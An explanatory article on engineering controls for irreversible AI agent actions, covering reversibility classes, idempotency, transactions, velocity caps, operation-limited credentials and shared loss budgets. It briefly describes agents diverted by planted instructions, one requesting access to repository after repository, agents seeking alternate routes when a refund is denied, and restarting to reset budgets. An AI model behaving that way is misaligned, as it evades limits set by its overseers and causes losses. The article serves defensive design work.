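# Velocity caps and transactional, idempotent actions for irreversible AI agent operations

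## Which agent actions are irreversible, and what can go wrong with them?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by calling tools, with some freedom over which calls to make. A tool call is a request to outside software, such as "refund this invoice", and its effect is the change it makes outside the agent, such as a payment, a deleted record or a delivered message. An action is irreversible when nobody can undo its effect, or when undoing it would take more money or effort than anyone would accept. Engineers have three main controls for such actions. A velocity cap limits the number of actions, or their total value, in a given period. An idempotent design makes a repeated request take effect only once. A transaction groups actions so that they take effect together or not at all, and it can hold back the irreversible ones until the rest have succeeded.

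Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8% of agent tool calls, in a sample of nearly a million, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified each call separately, without the rest of the session as context. About half of the calls came from software engineering, where old versions of a file are usually kept. The share will be much higher for an agent whose job is to pay out money.

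An online shop might use an agent for customer service. A customer writes that a $40 pair of headphones arrived broken. The agent looks up the order, marks it "refund in progress", asks the payment provider to return $40 to the customer's card, and emails a confirmation.

### Classes of effect

Looking up the order is read-only, so it changes nothing. Marking the order is reversible, since the agent or a clerk can set the field back to its old value. The refund is compensatable. The payment can't be erased, but a new $40 charge can bring the books back to an acceptable state. This involves a fee, some delay and a conversation with the customer, who has to agree to the charge. A second action meant to cancel the first is called a compensation. The confirmation email is irreversible once the customer has read it.

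Software can still hold the email back, however, before it leaves the shop's mail server. The agent is told that the message is queued, and the message goes out only when the refund has gone through. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026), a system that runs agents' tool calls as transactions, therefore classifies effects by whether a compensating action can undo them and whether they have to happen at the moment of the call. In its example, a travel-booking agent immediately reserves a refundable flight and a hotel with a cancellation fee, because it can cancel both, but delays the confirmation email.

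The rule is much older than AI agents. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, separated "protected" actions, which a database can and must undo if a transaction fails, from "real" ones, which nobody can undo. His examples of real actions were operations on cash dispensers and airplane wings, and he concluded that a real action must wait until the transaction commits, that is, until its success is final. (A third group, "unprotected" actions such as writing to a scratch file, needs no undoing at all.)

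Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) express the classes algebraically in *Revisable by Design*. Here, exec(*a*) is the change that action *a* makes to the world, and id is no change.

- Idempotent (I): *a* does not alter the world. Reading a file is an example.
- Reversible (R): some action *a*⁻¹ exists such that exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id, so that doing *a* and then its inverse leaves the world as it was. Creating a file and deleting it again is such a pair.
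- Compensable (K): *a* has no exact inverse, but some comp(*a*) leads to an acceptable state, as when a traveller cancels a ticket for a fee.
- Irreversible (X): no compensation exists, or its cost is prohibitive. They list settled financial transactions and the deletion of unique data without a backup.

A user may change their mind while the agent is at work, so that an action already taken conflicts with the new wish. For class I, the conflict carries no penalty. For class R, the penalty is that of performing the inverse action, which is typically small. Class K carries a penalty that no algorithm can avoid, and for class X nothing can satisfy the new wish in full. These results follow directly from the definitions of the classes. A better model or planner cannot lower the penalties after the action is taken, but better tools can, such as a payment interface with a cancellation command,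 and so can a workflow that leaves its irreversible steps until last.

Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio for a task *T*:

ρ(*T*) = (available tools in class I or R) / (all available tools)

The refund agent has four tools, two of them in I or R, so ρ = 0.5. They infer that in a run of *n* actions, at least (1 − ρ)*n* will, on average, carry an unavoidable cost. That holds only if the agent calls its tools about equally often. If a refund agent makes seven look-ups, one status change, one refund and one email, two of its ten actions carry such a cost, but the formula gives five. Because ρ doesn't account for how often the agent calls each tool, it is a poor guide to how much risk the agent runs.

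The sources also disagree on whether a sent email is compensable or irreversible. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable because a correction can follow it, and *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate graphical interfaces, treats an erroneous notification the same way. Mohammadi and colleagues class emails as irreversible, and *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) does the same for any intended delivery of content to an outsider. The answer depends largely on the content, since a second email can correct a message that promised $400 instead of $40 but can't repair one that showed a customer somebody else's home address. Because the same tool sends both, the cautious choice is to class the tool by its worst case.

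### Why the class depends on context

A tool's name often doesn't show whether its action can be reversed. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. If an agent overwrites a customer's delivery address by mistake, for example, the full old address must be on record. Whoever makes the repair must already have the right to write it back without another person's help. And no outside party may have seen or acted on the wrong address, because once a courier has printed the label, correcting the field does not redirect the parcel. A log of past changes meets the first condition but may not meet either of the others.

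An action that is reversible at first can become irreversible later. The shop can withdraw an email that is still in its outbox, but Vanlightly observes in *Remediation* that an email the wrong recipient has read can't be unread. Deleting a file is irreversible only if no backup exists. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a filter that scores an agent's calls before they run, has a tier for actions that count as reversible only while a stated condition holds. If the condition fails, the action's score drops to zero. *POLAR* scores a whole sequence by its least reversible step, so a refund followed by an email is no more reversible than the email.

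Undoing an agent's mistake can also erase other people's work. If a clerk adds a note to a customer's record after the agent's mistaken edit, restoring the earlier copy removes both the edit and the note.

Some actions can be undone only if someone prepared for it. A deleted database, for example, cannot be rebuilt unless its data was saved beforehand. *CoAgent* (2026), a scheme for several agents that work on the same systems, therefore builds each tool in three parts: one saves whatever an undo would need, one carries out the action, and one can restore the earlier state. Tools that send external mail or payments have no restoring part, and the scheme marks them as unrecoverable. For such payments, messages and disclosures, *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) rates compensation as useful but weaker than prevention.

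Waghmare and Sufi turn these considerations into five levels, each with a suggested policy. The agent may act freely when an action has no effect (R0), and may act and then notify when the prior state can be restored (R1). For compensable actions (R2), it should ask first or draw on a budget that a person has already approved. It should ask every time when recovery needs a human, an outside process or unbounded effort (R3), and should never act on its own when the effect is irreversible (R4). Applied strictly, the R4 rule would require a person to approve every confirmation email the shop sends, while the R2 rule could let a compensable $40,000 refund through without further approval if the budget were large enough. Waghmare and Sufi treat reversibility and severity separately, and a shop needs to judge both.

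### Reversible, idempotent, commutative

Whether an action is reversible is separate from whether it is safe to repeat. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding et al., 2022), the standard that governs web requests, defines a type of request as idempotent if several identical requests have the same intended effect on the server as one. Deletion is idempotent because the first request removes the record and a second changes nothing more, even though, as Mozilla's *Idempotent* notes, the reply will probably change from success to "not found". Deleting a record without a backup is therefore both idempotent and irreversible. Adding $10 to a customer's store credit is reversible but not idempotent, since subtracting $10 undoes it but sending the request twice adds $20.

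Zhai and colleagues use the label "Idempotent" more narrowly, for read-only actions alone, although the equation they attach to it, exec(*a*) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ exec(*a*), is also true of deletions. The web standard's term for essentially read-only requests is "safe", but these requests can still have side effects. Following an advertising link counts as safe, yet it often charges the advertiser. Waghmare and Sufi likewise warn that a database query beginning with SELECT, the usual command for reading, can call functions that do more than read.

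Two actions commute if either order gives the same result, written *op*₁ · *op*₂ ≡ *op*₂ · *op*₁ in *A Constraint-based Approach for Generating Transformation Patterns* (2015). This matters when undoing an action on a shared record. Suppose a customer's store credit is $50. The agent adds $10 by mistake, then a clerk correctly adds $5, bringing the balance to $65. Restoring the saved balance of $50 would erase the clerk's $5. Subtracting $10 gives the correct balance of $55, because additions and subtractions commute. Gray described this technique in 1981 and added that no one knew how far it would generalize. It fails in this example if the customer has already spent the credit and the balance cannot go below zero.

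| Action | Reversible? | Idempotent? | Commutative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the order status to "refunded" | Yes, if the old status is on record | Yes | No: with two different settings, the later one stands |
| Add $10 to store credit | Yes, until the customer spends it | No | Yes, with other additions and subtractions |
| Delete a record that has no backup | No | Yes | No: a request that re-creates the record gives a different result before and after |
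| Email a confirmation | No, once read | No | No: the customer goes by the latest message |

### Three ways for refunds to go wrong

Harm can build up from many small, permitted actions. Suppose the shop lets the agent refund up to $50 without approval, and the agent wrongly applies a rule about damaged goods to late parcels. A storm delays deliveries, and overnight the agent pays 4,000 refunds of $15, each under the limit, for a total loss of $60,000. A velocity cap of 100 refunds a night would have limited the loss to $1,500, though it would also have held up every deserved refund after the hundredth.

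A check can go out of date before the agent acts on it. At 10:00 the agent reads that an order has not shipped and begins to cancel it. At 10:01 the warehouse hands the parcel to a courier. At 10:02 the $40 refund goes out, and the customer ends up with both the goods and the money. This is called a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) race. Reading the order again just before sending the refund makes the error less likely but still possible. The solution is to use a conditional write, a change that the receiver applies only if the record is still in the state the caller saw, inside a transaction. The shop would mark the order "cancelled" only if it was still unshipped, and the transaction would hold the refund until that write succeeded.

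One action can also take effect twice. The agent requests the $40 refund, the provider pays it, and the connection fails before the reply arrives. The agent can't tell this from a refund that never happened, so it asks again, and the customer receives $80. An idempotent refund tool prevents the second payment, usually with an idempotency key, an identifier that marks both requests as the same refund.

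None of these controls can replace the others. Idempotency keys would not stop the 4,000 mistaken refunds, because each is a separate intended action with its own key. Transactions might not stop them either, because each refund may be based on a current order record. A velocity cap would not catch a double refund, since two small payments fall well within any sensible limit. Transactions can also prevent a confirmation email from going out for a refund that then fails. Where the steps have to take effect one at a time, a looser arrangement called a saga pairs each step with a compensating action.

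### What agents change

Conventional billing software can also pay thousands of wrong refunds, but AI agents now decide at machine speed whether a customer should get money back, a judgement clerks used to make. A clerk who misread the policy might get through fifty cases before a colleague noticed. People also approve fewer steps individually as they get used to an agent. Anthropic reported that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%, although the experienced users also interrupted it more often.

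In a conventional program, a developer fixes the order of the steps beforehand and can attach an undo to each one. An agent chooses its calls as it runs. It may pay before marking the order, refund half, or offer store credit instead, so the safeguards have to be placed at the tools, which every sequence of calls must use. In the design by Mohammadi and colleagues, the agent chooses the calls and separate software decides when their effects become final. A small adapter around each tool declares the class of its effect. These declarations must be correct, because an email tool wrongly labelled reversible sends its message at once.

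Agents also word the same request differently from run to run. The web standard defines idempotence in terms of identical requests, which a conventional program sends when it retries. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent restored from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its internal state, writes the request anew. The original might give the reason as "item arrived damaged" and the retry as "headphones broken on delivery". A server that recognises only identical requests as repeats will treat these as two different refunds and pay both.

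## How do velocity caps limit the harm from many small actions?

Velocity caps are meant for cases like the 4,000 mistaken storm refunds, where each payment was within its limit and only the total was wrong. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of research on agents, lists sequences of actions like this among the weaknesses of tool use.

### Why checking one action at a time is not enough

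Small error rates multiply. If an agent decides wrongly once in a thousand times, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 5,000 actions is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^5000 ≈ 0.993

or 99.3%. The expected number of errors is five. For a British retailer whose agent pays refunds of £40, that comes to £200, which the retailer can absorb.

The same error rate is much more dangerous when all the errors come from one wrong belief. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the agent misreads the refund policy at the start and applies that misreading to all 5,000 cases. The expected number of errors is still five, but the actual number is either zero or 5,000, and the bad outcome costs £200,000. Caps are mainly useful against errors that share a cause in this way. They do little about scattered errors, because a cap that halves the number of mistaken refunds also halves the number of deserved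 ones.

AI agents are likely to repeat errors, because a mistaken belief can stay in an agent's working context from one case to the next. The same belief can also appear in several agents at once. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, points out that many agents run on the same models, so a fault in one model affects every agent built on it. The study adds that the risks of such large-scale deployment are still mostly theoretical.

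Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *G-CARB*, measured how much harm can occur even when the rate per action is low. They used 984 recorded runs of a small language model on AgentDojo, a test that plants instructions meant to divert an agent from its task. They first calibrated a gate to keep the rate of harmful steps below 5%. The measured rate was 2.7%, yet 13.3% of the runs contained a harmful event, the same share as with no gate. One harmful action in a long run barely changes the rate per step, however much damage it does. When they calibrated the gate on harm per run instead, average harm fell below 5%, but with a second model the gate achieved this only by stopping almost every run.

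Human approval of each action doesn't solve the problem either, because reviewers tire. At ten refunds a minute, a reviewer has six seconds for each. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they became less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of prompts per session. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's figure that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity have both named approval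 fatigue as a core vulnerability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited resource. A reviewer can read each of five requests but, by the three-hundredth routine approval, is likely to approve a malicious one too.

Detection also tends to come late. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents produce more work than people can review, and warns that this can happen long before any visible failure. An agent that pays wrong refunds at night may run until the morning shift arrives. A cap limits the harm it can do before anyone notices the problem.

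### Three ways to count

The simplest cap uses a fixed window. The software counts actions, refuses more once the count reaches the limit, and resets the count to zero at the start of each hour. With a limit of 100 an hour, an agent can send 100 refunds at 10:59 and another 100 at 11:00, so 200 refunds go out in about a minute without exceeding the limit.

A sliding window removes this loophole. The software stores the time of each permitted action and, when a new request arrives, counts the actions from the previous 60 minutes. If there are already 100, the request has to wait until the oldest is more than an hour old, so no 60-minute period can contain more than 100 actions. The agent can still use all 100 in the first second, and the software has to store up to 100 timestamps for each agent or account it tracks.

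A token bucket controls bursts and the long-run rate separately. The bucket holds at most *b* tokens and refills at a rate of *r* tokens an hour. Each action costs one token. The software needs to store only the current number of tokens and the time of the last update, and at each request it computes

tokens = min(*b*, tokens + *r* × hours since the last update)

If at least one token is available, the limiter subtracts one and lets the action pass. Otherwise the action waits or fails. The check and the subtraction must happen as a single step, or two simultaneous requests could both use the last token.

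A bucket's capacity and its refill both count toward the number of actions it can pass in an hour. With *b* = 100 and *r* = 100 an hour, it can pass nearly 200, 100 from the full bucket and the rest from the refill, so it is no stricter over that hour than the fixed window. An operator who wants at most 100 actions in any hour must keep *b* + *r* at or below 100.

| Cap | Most actions in any one hour | Most actions in any eight hours |
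|---|---|---|
| Fixed window, 100 per clock hour | 200 | 900 |
| Sliding window, 100 in any 60 minutes | 100 | 800 |
| Token bucket, *b* = 20, *r* = 80 an hour | 100 | 660 |

The fixed window's figure for eight hours is 900 because a period that starts just before the hour touches nine clock hours.

### The most that a capped agent can lose

The token bucket gives a simple bound on loss. At the start of any period of length *T*, the bucket holds at most *b* tokens. During the period it gains at most *rT* more. Every action spends one, and the balance can't fall below zero, so the number of actions *N* satisfies

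*N* ≤ *b* + *rT*

If no single action can cause a loss of more than *v*, the total loss is at most *v*(*b* + *rT*). This limit is the same however fast the agent tries to act, whether it attempts one refund a minute or a thousand a second.

Suppose the British retailer's agent starts paying wrong refunds of £40 at ten a minute, and nobody notices for eight hours. Without a cap, it pays 4,800 refunds, costing £192,000. With *b* = 20 and *r* = 30 an hour, it can pay at most 20 + 30 × 8 = 260 refunds, which limits the loss to £10,400, about 18 times less.

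A cap can shorten *T*, the time from the first wrong action until someone stops the agent, if its first refusal triggers an alarm. At ten refunds a minute, this bucket empties in just over two minutes, which is a sign of trouble if refunds normally arrive at a few an hour. If a clerk responds to the alarm and halts the agent 15 minutes after the fault began, at most 27 refunds have gone out, for £1,080, so the alarm limits the loss more than the cap would alone.

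To limit its loss to *L*, a retailer can rearrange the formula and choose *r* ≤ (*L*/*v* − *b*)/*T*. With the same burst of 20, keeping an eight-hour loss to £2,000 would require a refill rate of at most 3.75 refunds an hour, which may be well below honest demand. Detecting the problem faster is often easier. If someone checks the agent every hour, a refill rate of 30 refunds an hour would keep the loss to £2,000.

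The bound holds only if every route to the money passes through the bucket and *v* is a real maximum for each action. Limiting the number of actions does not limit the amount of each one. If the agent can pay £5,000 in one refund, the same 260 refunds could cost £1.3 million.

### Knight Capital and the market access rule

This problem arose in stock markets before it arose with AI agents. On 1 August 2012, a fault at the American brokerage Knight Capital turned a few hundred customer orders into millions of trades. The US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened.

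Knight's order router split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders. Old code on the router, unused since 2003, had counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter elsewhere and did not retest the old code. In July 2012 a technician installing new software missed one of eight servers. When the market opened, a setting meant for the new software activated the old code on that server. Without the counter to stop it, the old code kept sending child orders.

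In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with unwanted net positions of about $3.5 billion in stocks it had bought and $3.15 billion in stocks it had sold short. It lost over $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of the fault.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that pointed to the fault, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and its staff generally did not read such messages. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position growing in an account with a $2 million limit, but that limit was not connected to the router. The monitoring tool relied on people to watch it, did not display the limits, raised no automatic alarm and fell behind as volume grew. Knight's engineers then removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code on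 those as well.

Knight therefore had a limit but no mechanism to enforce it. It also had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. For a refund agent, the equivalent would be to compare refunds paid with complaints received, which works however quickly or slowly the agent pays refunds.

In 2010, the SEC had already adopted a rule against this kind of accident. Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, requires brokers to set credit or capital limits in advance for each customer and for the firm as a whole, and to reject any order that would exceed them. Brokers must also reject orders that look like duplicates or exceed sensible price or size limits, "on an order-by-order basis or over a short period of time" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). In explaining the rule, the SEC insisted that the controls be automatic and act before an order reaches the market.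 Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

The precedent supports automatic limits over human monitoring, but it doesn't show how well a cap would work for agents in general. A broker can add up share orders by price, but a retailer has no equally obvious way to total actions as different as deleting a file and misdirecting an email.

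### What to count, and against whom

A cap can limit the number of actions or their value. *RATION* (2026), an access-control design for agents, distinguishes a limit on a single call from a limit on the total number or value of calls. The retailer could measure its bucket in pounds instead of refunds, with a capacity of £800 and a refill of £1,200 an hour. The eight-hour bound is again £10,400, but it now holds whatever the size of each refund, and no single refund can exceed £800. A value cap doesn't limit the number of refunds, so it would allow 80,000 refunds of one penny in a burst, each with its own processing fee and email. Emails and deletions often have no natural price, so they need a count cap. Most payment tools should have both kinds of cap, as well as a limit on each call.

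A cap can apply to each recipient, each agent or the whole bank account, and this choice determines which faults it contains. A cap on each recipient stops one customer from talking the agent into repeated refunds, but does nothing when the agent pays 4,800 different customers once each. A cap on each agent contains a faulty agent while the others keep working. A cap on the bank account covers all the agents together, but one faulty agent can use up the allowance for the rest. The market access rule requires limits at more than one level for similar reasons. Even when every agent stays within its own cap, their combined losses can be too high. In the simulation in *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026), purchases that all respected their own caps and rate limits still exceeded a shared loss limit in all 300 runs.

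An agent might also escape its cap by restarting or creating helpers, if each restart or new helper receives a full budget. The design by Parkinson and colleagues ties the budget to the owner's credentials, and helpers share the budget of the agent that created them.

A firm with several systems can divide the total limit among them. The SEC gives the example of a customer with a limit of $1,000,000 and access to five markets. The broker may set five separate limits of $200,000, but it may not raise one because another is not fully used, since a firm can't track usage across separate systems quickly enough. This keeps the customer within the total, but a customer who trades in only one market gets just a fifth of the credit. Other firms run several controls and never add them up, which FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, lists among the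 failings FINRA has found.

If the retailer subtracts a refund from the allowance only when the bank confirms payment, an agent could send hundreds of requests before the first confirmation arrives. Some brokers asked to count only completed trades toward their limits, and the SEC refused because exposure builds up too quickly. Brokers must count orders as they enter the market, although they may discount orders unlikely to lead to a trade if a reasonable model supports the discount. A refund agent should likewise use its token when it sends the request, and get it back only if the payment provider confirms that no money moved.

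### What happens above the cap

When an agent reaches its cap, the software can refuse the action, queue it or pass it to a person.

Refusing actions over the cap is the simplest response and gives the firmest bound. However, *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another path when a request is denied. An agent that can't send a refund may offer store credit or a gift card, so the cap has to cover every tool that gives away money. The agent may also repeat the request, so the refusal should state when capacity will next be available.

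A queue preserves mistaken refunds as well as deserved ones. In the British retailer example, 260 wrong refunds go out in eight hours and 4,540 remain in the queue. At 30 an hour, the queue empties in a little over six days, and the retailer will have lost the full £192,000. A queue limits harm only if someone examines it or the requests in it expire.

Escalating requests to a person brings back the problem of tired reviewers, unless the software groups the requests. In a worked example by Parkinson and colleagues, a coding agent is only meant to summarise a list of issues, but a planted instruction leads it to request access to one private repository (a store of code) after another. The owner receives a single notice covering 22 repositories, which is much easier to recognise as an attack than 22 separate prompts. The example is a simulation with invented settings, so it doesn't show how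 real owners would respond.

Brokers use a similar arrangement. A "hard" block rejects an order, and a "soft" block holds it until an employee releases it. FINRA recommends that the employee record the reason for each release and that a supervisor review those reasons separately. It also recommends a process for restoring limits after temporary increases, because firms have raised limits for a busy day and not lowered them afterward.

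### Limits on steps, operations and permissions

Some limits count steps within one task instead of actions per hour. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, derives how many attempts an agent can safely have. An attempt may end the run because the agent completes the task within its permissions, because it stops safely and reports that it can't continue, or because an outside monitor halts it. It may also end in "scope escape", which means that an action takes effect outside what the operator has allowed. If none of these happens, the agent tries again. The formula uses four symbols:

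- *e* is the probability that an attempt ends in an escape, given that the run has lasted that long.
- *h* is the probability that an attempt ends the run in any of these ways, including an escape.
- ε is the highest acceptable probability of an escape over the whole run.
- *K* is the largest number of attempts that keeps the risk within ε.

If *e* and *h* stay constant, the run reaches attempt *t* with probability (1 − *h*)^(*t* − 1). Multiplying this by *e* and adding up over *k* attempts gives the total probability of an escape:

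*F*(*k*) = (*e*/*h*) × [1 − (1 − *h*)^*k*]

Setting this to at most ε and solving for the number of attempts gives

*K* = floor(ln(1 − ε*h*/*e*) / ln(1 − *h*))

where "floor" means rounding down. With *e* = 0.001, *h* = 0.02 and ε = 0.01, the result is 11. Eleven attempts carry a risk of just under 1%, and a twelfth would raise it to nearly 1.1%. If ε is at least *e*/*h*, here 5%, no limit is necessary, because enough runs end in some other way first. An agent that readily admits defeat can therefore have more attempts for the same risk.

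The limit applies to one run. If an operator starts 100 independent runs a day with these values, the chance of at least one escape is about 63%, so the number of runs needs a cap too. The assumption of constant probabilities is doubtful, since an agent may take greater risks after several failures or when it knows its attempts are running out. Bouke warns that the formula gives no guarantee in such cases. He also found that none of 102 published safety evaluations reported everything needed to estimate the full model. The formula does not cover a mistaken refund that the agent had permission to pay, because that does not count as an escape.

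Agents usually carry a credential, a digital pass that outside systems accept until it expires at a set time. If an operator notices a problem and withdraws the agent's permission a minute before the credential expires, the agent can keep acting for that minute. The number of unauthorised operations it can perform is its speed multiplied by the remaining time. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) proposes credentials that expire after *n* operations instead. To continue, the agent must ask the issuing authority for a new credential, and the authority refuses if permission has been withdrawn. The agent can then perform at most *n* unauthorised operations with each credential, however fast it works.

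In a simulation with an agent that performed 100 operations per time step, a credential valid for 60 steps allowed 6,000 unauthorised operations, and one valid for 50 operations allowed 50. These figures follow directly from the formulas, so the simulation confirms the arithmetic but is little evidence of how real systems behave. The advantage of an operation limit depends on how fast the agents act. In a second scenario, with ten slower agents in a banking system, the operation limit allowed about 32 unauthorised operations on average and the time limit about 30. Renewing a credential requires an extra round trip to the authority, which happens once every 50 operations with a limit of 50 and once every ten with a limit of 10.

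A velocity cap limits a faulty agent even if nobody has noticed the fault, while a credential with an operation limit does not, because the authority keeps renewing it until someone withdraws permission. The retailer's agent would renew its credential every 50 refunds and pay all 4,800. But a velocity cap alone lets an agent with a still-valid credential continue at the permitted rate after the operator has tried to stop it. The two work well together because the cap limits loss before the fault is detected and the credential limits it afterwards.

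Parkinson and colleagues apply the token bucket to permissions. Their agent starts with few permissions, and holding more uses up a budget that refills over time. In their example, permission to read uses one unit a minute, permission to write uses three and permission to administer uses nine. Repeated requests and risky combinations use extra units. When the budget reaches zero, the agent loses all its extra permissions. The bound has the same form as before. The permissions held, weighted by power and added up over time, can't exceed the opening budget plus the refill and any extra amount that the owner approves.

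This approach discourages an agent from holding write access for an hour when it needs six minutes. In the worked example, an agent that starts with read access, requests write access only when it has a fix, and then gives up both uses 93 units of its budget. An agent that requests both for 20 minutes at the start uses 240. Parkinson and colleagues offer these numbers as an illustration and leave open whether agents would respond to the incentives. They also note that the budget limits exposure, not harm, since a few seconds of access are enough to leak a secret. In their attack example, the agent obtained read access to eight private repositories before the budget ran out, and a separate, absolute rule prevented it from publishing the contents.

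### Where caps fail

A cap on the number of actions does not stop a single catastrophic one. Deleting the only copy of a customer database uses one token, the same as deleting a temporary file. Parakhin acknowledges a related weakness, that an attacker who controls an agent could choose the *n* most damaging operations. Value caps help with payments, but other severe actions need a separate check, such as human approval.

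Simulations in *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) suggest that a running total can increase serious failures if it takes scrutiny away from riskier actions. Each run had 20 actions, and a controller could execute each one directly, verify it, try it in a sandbox or send it to a person. When the controller weighed each action by its probability of failure and its consequences, 7.02% of runs suffered a serious failure. Adding a risk budget for the whole run, which forced extra checks once it was used up, raised that figure to 11.82% with the same total amount of computing. The budget often ran out late in a run, and the controller then put its effort into checking low-risk actions.

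The result is limited evidence against caps. Zhang and colleagues assumed how effective each kind of check would be, and the version with the budget sent only about half as many actions to human approval, which probably explains part of the increase. Their budget also moved actions to other checks instead of halting the agent. Still, the finding is a reason to count only consequential actions toward a cap. If looking up an order draws on the same tokens as refunding it, an agent can exhaust its allowance on harmless work, and the operator will be tempted to raise the cap.

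Caps also block legitimate bursts. If the retailer recalls a faulty kettle and 900 customers claim refunds in one morning, a bucket with *b* = 20 and *r* = 30 makes the last of them wait more than 29 hours. Increasing the capacity to 1,000 would solve this, but would raise the worst eight-hour loss from £10,400 to £49,600 every day of the year. An increase for that product that expires on a set date is better, but someone has to know about the recall in advance. An attacker can also block real customers' refunds by provoking the agent into using up its allowance. Parkinson and colleagues regard this as a loss of availability and not of safety, although the delay may still matter to a customer waiting for a refund.

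Slow harm is harder to limit because it never reaches the cap. One wrong refund of £40 an hour, around the clock, uses a thirtieth of the retailer's refill rate. Over a year it costs £350,400, more than the eight-hour accident would have cost with no cap. The loss bound still holds, but over a year it is about £10.5 million, which is too high to be much use. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, recommends limits on both short bursts and rolling totals. A monthly cap would catch more of this slow harm, but not all of it, because if the retailer normally pays 200 refunds a day, 24 wrong ones add 12%, which could pass for ordinary variation.

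Random checks suit this case better. If a clerk examines 20 of the 224 refunds each day, the sample has about a 90% chance of including at least one of the wrong ones, and 20 are few enough to read carefully.

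## Do limits on each agent protect against many agents acting together?

A company can cap each of its agents and still lose more than it can afford, because a cap on one agent doesn't depend on what the others spend. In an example from Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's *The Irreversibility Budget*, a company runs fifty purchasing agents, one for each product line. Each has a rate limit and may place orders of up to $50,000. The company will accept a total of $250,000 of exposure in a trading day, where exposure is the money it would lose after cancelling, returning or reselling whatever it can.

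Normally the agents buy at different times and stay within that figure. Then a supplier's prices jump, an alert reaches all fifty agents, and buying immediately makes sense for each of them. If every agent places a single order at its cap, the company commits $2.5 million, and nobody has approved a position of that size.

### How the irreversibility budget works

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose an irreversibility budget, a shared running total of the loss that the company could not recover. Software between the agents and the outside world keeps this total and handles each order in four steps.

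1. It prices the order. The price, or charge, is a cautious estimate of the loss that would remain after any refund, cancellation or resale.
2. It checks the charge against the accounts of the agent, the agent's workflow (a group of agents on one job) and the company.
3. If all three accounts have room, it reserves the charge in each of them before the order goes out. If any of them lacks room, it refuses the order or passes it to a person.
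4. When the order goes through, it confirms the reservation, and the charge counts against the budget until the budget renews. If the agent cancels the order, or a compensation recovers the money, it releases the charge.

For a charge *c*, each account with a budget *B* must satisfy

reserved + committed + *c* ≤ *B*

In the simulation, the company recovers 75% of an order's value on average, but less than about 48% in the worst 5% of cases. The software deducts the loss at 48% recovery from the budget, so a $20,000 order uses $10,400, although the average loss is $5,000.

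Suppose an agent with an unused budget of $20,000 requests that order. Its workflow has used $60,000 of its $100,000 budget, and the company has used $243,000 of its $250,000. The order fits within the agent's and the workflow's budgets, but it would bring the company's total to $253,400, so the software refuses it. As with a token bucket, the software has to check the budgets and reserve the amount in a single step, because an alert makes many agents send requests at nearly the same moment.

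If the company split its tolerance into fifty fixed shares, as a broker may split a customer's limit among markets, each agent would have only $5,000, enough for an order of about $9,600. The median order in the simulation is about $15,000, so most ordinary purchases would fail.

The market access rule already requires stockbrokers to have a firm-wide limit of this kind. The accounting is harder for a company's agents, because a draft order that the supplier will cancel for free and a signed long-term contract may have the same face value but expose the company to very different losses. In a simulated mix of refundable and final transactions, a cap that priced each type separately let through 1.8 times as much value as a cap on face value. The ratio fell to 1.2 as the types became more alike.

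### Why the price must come from outside the agent

An agent that sets its own charges can undercharge the account by describing a final payment as refundable, either by mistake or because someone planted an instruction in a document it read. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler therefore have the software determine each action's type from the tool the agent calls and the address and format of the request. A receipt later confirms what happened. If the software doesn't recognise an action, it applies the highest charge among the types that could match. Splitting a large order into many small ones doesn't help an agent much, because the charge depends on the total value, not the number of orders.

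*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) takes the same approach to pricing. The language model proposes an action, and fixed code prices it by comparing it with a safer default, such as drafting a large refund for a person to sign. The threshold for a "large" payment does not depend on the remaining budget, so an agent with a big budget cannot have its big refunds treated as minor. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler classify Chen's design as a control on a single agent's run, which would not catch fifty agents buying together.

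Outside pricing still relies on people to write the description of each tool. If someone marks a final payment as refundable, the software will underprice every payment of that type.

### What happened in the simulation

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested the budget on simulated agents. Each run had 1,000 time steps. An agent normally had a 0.05% chance of requesting an order in any step, but for 50 steps after the alert the chance was 5%. Fifty agents therefore made about 24 requests in the 950 quiet steps and about 125 in the 50 steps after the alert.

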